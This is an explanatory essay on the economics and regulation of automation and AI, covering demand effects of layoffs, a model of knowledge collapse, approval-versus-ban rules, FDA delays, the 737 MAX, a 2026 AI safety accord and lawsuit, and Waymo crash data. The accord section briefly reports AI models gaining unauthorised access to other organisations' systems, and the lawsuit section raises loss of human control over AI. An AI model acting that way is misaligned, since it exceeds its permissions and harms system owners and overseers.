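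The main version of the model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. If they do spend some, the problem in the example is smaller but remains, because automation saves the owners only 10 per firm while workers' spending falls by 30.

A more serious omission from the model is that the 50 each firm pays for its AI becomes income for the AI company's staff and owners, and for the people who supply its chips and electricity. If they spent half of it on the ten firms' products, as the workers did, the lost spending would be 5 rather than 30, and each firm would gain 5 when all of them automated. The recipients might spend less than workers would, or live abroad, but they would surely spend some of it. Governments and central banks also try to support spending when it falls across the economy.

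The harshest version of the trap therefore occurs only when AI costs almost as much as the workers it replaces, which makes it another case of so-so automation. A milder version can occur with much cheaper AI. If AI costs 30% of the wage, tasks become steadily harder to automate, and workers recover 30% of their lost income, a large number of competing firms would automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profits.

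Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. The clearest sign would be profits falling across an industry while its firms cut staff and costs. *The AI Layoff Trap*, which appeared in March 2026, acknowledges that this would take faster and larger job losses than had occurred by then, and describes the problem as a vulnerability rather than a present crisis.

### Knowledge that everyone uses

A doctor needs to know about diseases in general and about the patient in front of her. When she investigates a puzzling case, she mainly wants to help that patient, but she may also learn something that other doctors can use. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study what happens when AI answers her questions about the patient so well that she stops investigating.

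Each person in the model decides how much effort to put into learning. That effort gives her knowledge of her own situation, which benefits her, and adds a little to the general knowledge that later generations inherit, for which she gets no reward. When AI advice tells her about her own situation, she can get a good answer with less work, so she sensibly makes less effort. As a result, later generations inherit less general knowledge.

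#### The stock of knowledge

Let $X_t$ measure how accurately generation $t$ understands the world in general. The next generation's knowledge follows from

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2.$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who share what they learn, and $\lambda_G$ is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge. The last term, $\Sigma^2$, represents changes in the world, such as new diseases or financial products, that make old knowledge less accurate.

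Suppose that $\Sigma^2$ is 0.1, the stock of knowledge is 5, and people's efforts add another 5 in each generation. Then $1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2$, so the next generation also has $1/0.2 = 5$. If AI advice halves what people add, the stock drops to about 4.3 in the next generation and eventually settles at 3.9.

It may not settle there, however, because effort also depends on the stock of general knowledge. Knowing a patient's symptoms is of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. As general knowledge declines, learning about particular cases becomes less worthwhile, so people make even less effort.

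#### The tipping point

Whether this spiral stops depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards of learning. When the stock $X$ is small, people have to add about $\Sigma^2X^2$ per generation to maintain it. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so if a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by $\varepsilon$%, effort is roughly proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$.

Now suppose the stock of knowledge halves, so that maintaining it takes only a quarter as much effort as before. Knowledge recovers if effort stays above that level, which happens when $\varepsilon$ is below 4, and declines further if $\varepsilon$ is above 4. For example, effort falls by half when $\varepsilon$ is 2, but to an eighth when $\varepsilon$ is 6.

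Below 4, more accurate AI advice reduces general knowledge, but only gradually. Above 4, society has a tipping point, where knowledge recovers from a shock if enough of it remains and otherwise dwindles towards zero. More accurate advice raises the amount needed for recovery, until no starting amount is enough. Close to that level of accuracy, a small improvement in AI can cause a very large loss of knowledge in the long run.

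An $\varepsilon$ of 4 is a strong response. The tax model above assumes an elasticity of only 0.7 for how people's willingness to work responds to pay. Learning may be more responsive than working hours, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how responsive it is. The figure of 4 also depends on their assumptions, and would be higher if people's contributions to general knowledge fell more slowly than their effort.

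#### Why the best accuracy may be intermediate

Because good decisions require both kinds of knowledge, improving one while losing the other can make people worse off. These invented figures show the pattern after society has had time to adjust, assuming that the two kinds of mistake are independent:

| Accuracy of AI advice | Chance of being right about the general facts | Chance of being right about the case | Chance of being right about both |
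|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Moderate | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Nearly perfect | 20% | 99% | 20% |

At first, more accurate advice helps a lot and does little harm. Later improvements add less, because the advice is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own situation, welfare in their model rises to a single peak and then falls as advice becomes more accurate. If even slightly accurate advice does enough harm, the best accuracy could be zero.

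They therefore consider deliberately making AI's personal advice less accurate. If knowledge had fallen too far, a regulator would first block all such advice so that people had to learn for themselves. Once knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. Helping more people share what they learn, by contrast, always raises welfare in the model and makes collapse less likely.

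#### Objections to an accuracy limit

A limit on AI accuracy would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice now, for the sake of knowledge that might benefit others decades later. The harm would be fairly certain, but the benefit depends on a model that its creators call "purely theoretical". They haven't calibrated it to data, so nobody can tell whether today's AI is above or below the best accuracy. If it is below, a limit would only do harm.

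The model also assumes that people are identical and live for one period, so nobody studies now to make better decisions later in life, and nobody specialises in research. Real societies pay scientists to produce general knowledge, and some people investigate things out of curiosity. In the numerical example above, if researchers added 1 unit every generation, the stock would never fall below about 2.7, even if everyone else stopped learning.

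AI can add to general knowledge in the same way, and already does in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when AI contributes like this, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. But they treat the amount AI discovers as fixed, even as its advice improves. An AI that is much better at diagnosing patients may also be much better at medical research, in which case general knowledge could rise while doctors learn less.

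Some evidence suggests that AI use reduces public contributions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT handles well. These studies support the first step of the argument, but some of the questions no longer posted on Stack Overflow may have been repetitive and added little. A government worried about this could pay people to do research or publish what they learn, which would not make anyone's advice worse.

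### Should governments steer technology?

Several of these arguments support discouraging some kinds of automation. EIG objects that governments don't know enough to choose which ones. They would have to predict whether workers will use a technology as a tool or lose their jobs to it, how much it will raise productivity, and whether it will create jobs in other industries. They would also have to guess what later inventions it might make possible. Even inventors find this hard. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, described it in 1964 as "a solution seeking a problem". Mechanical telephone switches looked like so-so automation, but they led to today's digital networks.

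The economist Lawrence Katz makes a similar point about driverless lorries in his comments on the tax paper. They could make long-distance transport so cheap and fast that firms could sell fresh food and craft goods across the country, creating new markets and more jobs in local delivery, even though they might seem to replace many drivers for a small saving. He adds that firms would relabel their equipment to avoid an automation tax, and that discouraging automation could lead to job losses in industries with foreign competitors.

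EIG also worries that large AI companies would use their technical expertise to shape the rules in their favour and shut out smaller rivals. It would rather help displaced workers find new jobs, which is useful whether or not AI turns out to be very disruptive.

Governments already steer technology through taxes, so a government that keeps its present tax code is still influencing technology. When Congress lets firms deduct the full cost of a machine immediately, it changes which machines they buy, even if nobody in Congress knows how those machines will affect employment. Some governments have reduced the incentive to automate. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea cut its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada introduced an excise tax on autonomous vehicles.

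This reply doesn't show that governments can identify bad technologies, but some reforms don't require them to. To set an accuracy limit, a government would have to estimate the best level of accuracy, and to tax lost demand, it would have to estimate what displaced workers would have spent. Lower payroll taxes would instead make all workers cheaper to employ and leave firms to decide which machines are still worth buying. Acemoglu suggested this in the discussion of the tax paper, along with smaller subsidies for capital, in case an automation tax proved impractical.

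Such a reform is harder to dismiss by pleading ignorance, but somebody would still have to pay for it. In the tax model, the money comes from higher taxes on capital, which Watson expects to reduce investment and eventually wages. Whether he is right depends largely on how strongly savers respond, which is the most disputed number in the model.

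## The two errors a regulator can make

Taxes make some machines cheaper or more expensive but leave firms to decide which ones to buy. A regulator often decides whether anyone may use a drug, an aircraft or a driverless taxi at all. It can err by blocking something that would have done good or by permitting something that does harm. Guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely, because a regulator that asks for more evidence delays good products as well as bad ones.

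### When to permit a risky technology

Suppose a technology brings a benefit $B$ if it is safe and a loss $L$ if it isn't, and the probability that it is unsafe is $p$. A ban is worth nothing either way. Permission is worth, on average,

$$(1-p)B - pL,$$

which is more than zero when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If $B$ is 10 and $L$ is 90, the regulator should permit the technology only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 10%. At a chance of 20%, full approval is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 90 = -10$, so a ban is better.

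That ban will probably prove unnecessary, since the technology has a four in five chance of being safe. A regulator can therefore make sensible decisions and still block many good products. The rule can also favour allowing a product that will probably fail. If dying patients could gain 90 from an experimental drug that works and lose only 10 from one that fails, the regulator should let them try it unless it is more than 90% likely to fail.

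### What a trial is worth

A regulator can also allow a technology on a small scale first. A trial at one-tenth scale brings a tenth of the gain or loss, which is worth −1 on average. If the trial reveals whether the technology is safe, the regulator can then approve it only if it is, which is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average. The total is +7, far better than either a ban or full approval without a trial.

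That figure depends on a cheap, quick and informative trial.

| What the regulator does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Approves the technology in full | −10 |
| Bans it | 0 |
| Runs a trial that reveals the truth | +7 |
| Runs the same trial, but the delay costs half the later benefit | +3 |
| Runs a trial that catches half of unsafe technologies, and approves if nothing goes wrong | −2 |
| Runs a trial that causes the whole loss if the technology is unsafe | −9.2 |

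In the fifth row, a trial without problems lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 11%. That is still above the 10% limit, so the regulator should refuse approval anyway, and the trial was a waste. The trial would be worth running only if it caught at least 61% of unsafe technologies.

Small trials are worst at finding rare harms, just as a driver can't judge a very reliable car from her own experience. A trial with 3,000 patients would probably see no deaths from a drug that kills one in 10,000. If one patient did die, the death might look like a coincidence.

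The last row describes harm that nobody can contain or undo, such as the harm from an organism that has spread in the wild. With these figures, a trial that reveals the truth is worth running only if it risks less than about half of the full loss.

Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, by the economist Joshua Gans, argues for small experiments with AI instead of a pause, because they can reveal harms while the damage can still be limited. This is good advice for a tutoring program that a few schools can try for a term, but it is much less helpful for a danger that appears only when millions of people use a system, or that a single use could cause.

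### Why nobody counts the victims of delay

If a regulator approves a drug that harms people, the victims can be identified, and their families can complain to newspapers and politicians. Someone who dies because a drug arrived two years late appears to have died of her illness, and her family may never learn that the drug would have saved her. An official who worries about being blamed therefore has a reason to ask for one more study before approving a drug.

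The best-known attempt to measure the harm done by cautious regulation concerns American drugs. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, and in 1962 Congress responded by requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the money people saved by not buying useless drugs with the benefits they lost because fewer new drugs appeared. He estimated that the lost benefits were much larger, with a net cost equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

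The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s and 17 a year in the late 1960s. But the law may not explain the whole fall. The economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require the same proof. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the law may have roughly halved research productivity.

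Critics can also question how Peltzman valued drugs. He relied largely on what people were willing to buy, and partly on experts' evaluations, but Congress had acted because it doubted that patients and doctors could tell which drugs worked.

Defenders of the FDA argue that the protection it provides far outweighs the harm caused by delay. *Deadly Overcaution*, a critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours less regulation, says they always come back to thalidomide. That example helps them less than it seems to, because the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under an older law that required evidence of safety. The case therefore supports checking that drugs are safe, but is little help in deciding whether companies should also have to prove that they work. A better argument for the 1962 law is that a useless drug can do serious harm if a patient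 takes it instead of one that works.

More recent evidence partly supports Peltzman. *Peltzman Revisited*, a 2021 paper by Casey Mulligan, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But companies had first tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of people, so the vaccines' success is a reason to run trials and reviews faster rather than to skip them.

### Why dangerous products get through

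Regulators also permit things they should have stopped, partly because the firm that makes a product knows much more about it than they do. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example. Two of the planes crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The aircraft had an automated system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also hadn't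 told airline pilots that MCAS existed.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. Some of the people checking the aircraft for the FAA were Boeing employees, who had to protect the public from mistakes that their own employer would pay to correct. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

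A firm that withholds a bad test result lowers the regulator's estimate of $p$ without changing the real danger. The regulator can then follow the rule and still approve a product it should have rejected.

This doesn't mean regulators should do all the checking themselves. The FAA would need a very large staff to examine every part of every aircraft, and flying became much safer over the decades when it delegated some of this work. A cheaper remedy would be for the regulator to decide for itself which parts could bring down an aircraft, and check those. It would still need engineers good enough to recognise them.

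### Collingridge's dilemma

A regulator that waits for better evidence may wait too long. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it, workers have trained for it and other things depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

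A town council in 1910, for example, could have kept cars out of the centre with a few signs, but had little reason to. A council that wants to do so today has to deal with suburbs, supermarkets and jobs that people can reach only by car.

Collingridge wanted societies to favour technologies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly, and to keep alternatives available, rather than have regulators try harder to predict the future. For automation, this might mean keeping paper records for a few years after a hospital moves to a new system, or retaining some staff who can do the work by hand. Such measures look wasteful if nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut.

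### The precautionary principle

Some people think regulators should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists. In the strongest version of this precautionary principle, whoever wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because every option carries risks. Permitting a drug may kill people, but so may blocking it. Closing nuclear power stations avoids the risk of an accident, but may mean burning more coal. A regulator that applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers, especially new and vivid ones, and neglect others.

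Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that hardly anyone proposes the strong version. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That leaves room to weigh the harm the measures themselves might do.

Defenders of precaution also cite a 2013 European Environment Agency review of 88 cases that people had described as regulatory false alarms, which found that only four were. They also point out that governments ignored early warnings about asbestos for decades. This is useful evidence that critics exaggerate how often precaution goes wrong. But such a list can't include a medicine that a company never developed because the rules made it too expensive, so the review probably missed some of the harm that precaution causes.

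The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Sunstein also supports extra caution where harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. Both still have to decide what to do when nobody knows $p$. If $B$ is 10, $L$ is 90 and experts' estimates of $p$ range from 2% to 40%, the rule supports approval at 2% and a ban at 40%. If $L$ is a million instead, the regulator should permit the technology only if $p$ is below about 1 in 100,000, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new technology that precisely.

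The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that regulators should guard against the worst case when three things are true: they can't estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. This rule works well for a slightly better floor polish that might poison rivers, but it is hard to apply to a drug or an AI system that might cure a common cancer, because people care a great deal about that gain.

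Regulators could also try harder to estimate the loss. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so their first figures might be badly wrong. But critics could challenge a published figure and its assumptions more easily than a general sense of alarm.

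### The case for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast society should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, and some industries that adopt the technology may be unable to stop using it. The best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

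They also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Suppose an industry gains 2 by adopting a technology this year instead of next year, when everyone will know whether it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case an industry that has adopted it can't switch back and loses an amount equal to next year's productivity.

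| Productivity next year | Gain from adopting now | Expected loss from adopting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (slow progress) | 2 | 1.2 | Adopt now |
| 15 (fast progress) | 2 | 3 | Wait |

By waiting, the industry gives up only this year's gain, because it can still adopt the technology next year if it proves safe. Faster progress increases what the industry could lose by adopting now without increasing what it gains from the extra year.

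In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear some of the damage. A single rule for all industries helps but generally isn't enough, because a mistake may be easy to reverse in one industry and permanent in another. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour combining a tax on the technology with restrictions in particular industries.

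The weak point in the argument for waiting is its assumption that waiting reveals the danger. Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if adoption is reversible. Both arguments can be right about different harms. A hospital will learn more about a scheduling program by using it for a month than by waiting for a year, and can drop it if it fails. But public use is the wrong way to find out whether an AI system can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

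### The 2026 dispute over AI

In 2026, Americans were arguing about both errors. Some thought the government was letting AI companies take unacceptable risks, while others feared it would hold back a technology that could do enormous good.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

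1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The companies had a pressing reason to act because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

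The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". In early December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board reviews by then.

Supporters can fairly claim that the accord was quick. Six competitors accepted outside audits in a single document and set dates about two months later, while Congress might have argued for years. Legislators also know less about these systems than the companies do, and could easily write detailed rules that became useless within months. They might learn from the audits which rules would help, and the signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that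 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job.

The 737 MAX gives critics good reason to worry. Each AI company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor may not want to upset a valuable client. The FAA could at least refuse to certify the aircraft or ground it, but the US government has no such general power over AI models. Under an order from June 2026, companies can give national security agencies early access to their models, but the agencies can't block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all the December deadlines before anyone had audited any model.

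The accord is better than no outside checks, but it depends on companies acting on unfavorable audit findings about their own products. Its first real test will come when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model the client wants to release.

#### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

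The plaintiffs' strongest argument is that people could permanently lose control of AI, and nobody could then correct the mistake. They also quote the companies' leaders. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and no regulator would approve a new pill if the drug company's chief executive said that about it.

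At $p = 0.25$, the rule supports going ahead only if the benefit of a good outcome is more than a third of the loss from a bad one. If the loss is human extinction, few people would accept that. But Amodei's figure is about the future of AI in general, and the court could stop only the companies in front of it.

How much a halt would achieve therefore depends on what everyone else does. With $B$ at 10 and $L$ at 90, ending all development would prevent an expected loss of 22.5 and give up an expected benefit of 7.5, so it would be worthwhile. But if developers elsewhere carried on and the risk fell only from 25% to 20%, the halt would prevent an expected loss of 4.5, and would be a mistake if it gave up more expected benefit than that. Trump argues that the United States has to move fast to stay ahead of competitors such as China. This is a good objection to a halt in one country, but it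 also gives governments a reason to seek an international agreement.

#### Rules that block useful AI

People who want fewer restrictions can point to benefits that rules already prevent or delay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to driverless cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers. A lawyer might well give better advice than a chatbot, but a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer may get no advice at all if the law forbids a chatbot to give it. Tenants like her are as hard to count as patients who die waiting for a drug.

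Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents for medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. Patents are a rough measure of useful inventions, and some of the missing implants may have been dangerous, but with a fall that large, others would probably have helped patients.

This argument works best for uses whose mistakes affect few people and can be corrected. A bad letter to a landlord can do real damage, but a lawyer or a court may be able to repair it. The same argument can't justify releasing a model that might help someone start an epidemic, so people can consistently support looser rules for legal advice and stricter ones for the most capable models.

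#### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues think people in the dispute give too little attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They criticise both those who rely mainly on slowing AI down and those who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them. They agree that slowing down can provide useful time, but because they expect capable AI to be widely available anyway, they think society also needs defences that work when somebody misuses a model or a model misbehaves.

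Resilience raises the limit in the permit rule by reducing $L$. In the original example, $L$ was 90, so the regulator should have refused a technology with a 20% chance of being unsafe. If better preparation cut the loss to 30, the limit would rise from 10% to 25%, and approval would be worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = +2$. Preparation can therefore make it reasonable to accept a technology that is no safer than before. It also helps against models from companies and countries that ignore the rules, which neither the accord nor the lawsuit can do.

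A water company that can still run its pumps by hand is more resilient to hackers, faulty AI systems and floods. But keeping that ability costs money every year, and much of the benefit goes to the company's customers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against its risks.

Resilience also can't do much about a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover. Kapoor and colleagues call for a range of other defences, including work on making AI systems behave as intended. They also expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which they think will limit how fast AI changes society. That would give governments more time to prepare, but slow adaptation could also delay their preparations.

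## Regulating driverless cars: the cost of delay and the cost of leniency

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to give some idea of the harm done by regulating them too strictly or too leniently. In 2017, before the public could hail one, two researchers tried to work out how long regulators should wait to allow driverless cars on the road.

### The RAND forecast

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND compared three policies in *The Enemy of Good*. A regulator could let people buy driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, or wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the choice with two scenarios.

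| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, which makes them about as safe as the cars in the delayed scenario. Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths because the delayed cars arrive so much later. Kalra and Groves modeled 500 futures, varying how fast the cars improved and how quickly people bought them. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of these futures, and in the long term in all of them.

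Very few of those lives would be saved by the first cars' small safety advantage. Human drivers killed about 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer covered 5% of the miles, they would save about 185 lives a year, whereas cars that were 90% safer and covered half the miles would save about 16,650. Early release saves so many lives because it brings the second situation closer, which it does only if cars need a lot of driving on public roads to improve. *The Enemy of Good* accepts that waiting would lead to few additional deaths if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but calls such improvement implausible.

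The result is a forecast only in a limited sense, since Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user supplies those guesses, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The model also leaves out politics. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and thought the right safety threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband ran a driverless-vehicle company and said he had no influence on the work.

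### What has happened since

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year the early scenario begins. Adoption has barely started. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) points out that Waymo runs its cars only in fleets. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

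Safety has improved much faster than in the scenario. Waymo's cars already have about 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, and the company reached that level with a few thousand cars. At least one company, then, seems to have met the condition that RAND thought implausible.

This weakens the case for selling the public driverless cars that are barely better than people at driving, since a small fleet can apparently learn enough. But Waymo learned on real streets with real passengers, so this doesn't show that regulators should have kept the cars off the road until they were nearly perfect. It mostly supports letting companies start small and expand as their record improves.

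### Waymo's record and how it is built

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers. The figures cover crashes through June 2026, including those that were someone else's fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

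That comes to 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 55 fewer with a serious injury or death.

Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

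The last step is open to doubt because it raises the human crash rate by almost half and the true share may vary from city to city. But even without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag and serious-injury figures don't use the adjustment.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, such as those in which an airbag opened. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. But it had only 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

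Many of the remaining crashes happen when another driver rear-ends a Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human-driven ones. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, so Waymo's advantage isn't just that its cars are new.

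### Zipper's reasons for doubt

David Zipper, a transport specialist at MIT, argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that enthusiasts have concluded too soon that robotaxis are safer. He draws on interviews with several independent researchers. The Argument published a reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, in which the writer discloses that her wife works at Google.

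Waymo's benchmark covers the same kinds of street that its cars drive on, rather than all American driving. It therefore already accounts for an objection from one of Zipper's experts, that Waymo mostly drives on slow city streets. But because Waymo mostly drives on those streets, its record provides very little evidence about freeways.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, would expect a robotaxi to do a third as much harm to its occupants as a regular taxi for this reason alone. But airbags can open even in an empty car, and crashes that set them off have fallen as much as crashes that cause injuries. Empty cars can also injure pedestrians, and crashes that do so have fallen by 93%.

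Zipper has a stronger argument about the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations. Outsiders don't know how often the cars need this help. The crash counts already reflect whatever help the cars had, so the past record still stands. But reliance on remote staff could matter a lot in future, if the fleet grows faster than the staff or many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in the middle of busy junctions.

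Software changes raise a similar problem. Koopman thinks companies should restart their count of miles after a major update, because a bad one could make every car dangerous overnight. But if they did this after every major update, no company would ever collect enough miles. A sensible compromise is to trust the long record less after a big change and watch the first few million miles closely.

Zipper also points out that convenient taxis may lead people to travel more. If driverless cars were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%, since $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$. With an 82% reduction in the crash rate, however, driving would have to rise to more than five times its current level to cancel the gain. Waymo replied that driving would have to rise by over 80%, which understates the increase needed. The comparison is less favourable to driverless cars when a passenger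 would otherwise have taken a train, which is safer than any car.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong, but it doesn't apply to other companies' cars. Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, but not their miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. Requiring every company to report its miles would be one of the cheapest improvements a regulator could make.

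### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Suppose human drivers cause a certain harm at a rate of $F$ per mile. A car that is no better than they are has a chance of $(1-F)^n$ of driving $n$ miles without causing it. To be 95% confident that the car is better, a regulator needs a clean run so long that this chance falls to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, uses American rates of 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their rates are no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 4 million miles without an injury and 275 million without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the longer distance. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would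 have to observe about 96 deaths.

Zipper and The Argument disagree about how to interpret Waymo's few fatal crashes. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes. Zipper quotes a researcher who divided the miles by the crashes to get about 64 million miles per death, worse than the average American driver's 80 million. But a crash that kills one person often involves two or more vehicles, and this method counts the whole death against Waymo. The Argument calculates that, counted the same way, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash every 56 million miles.

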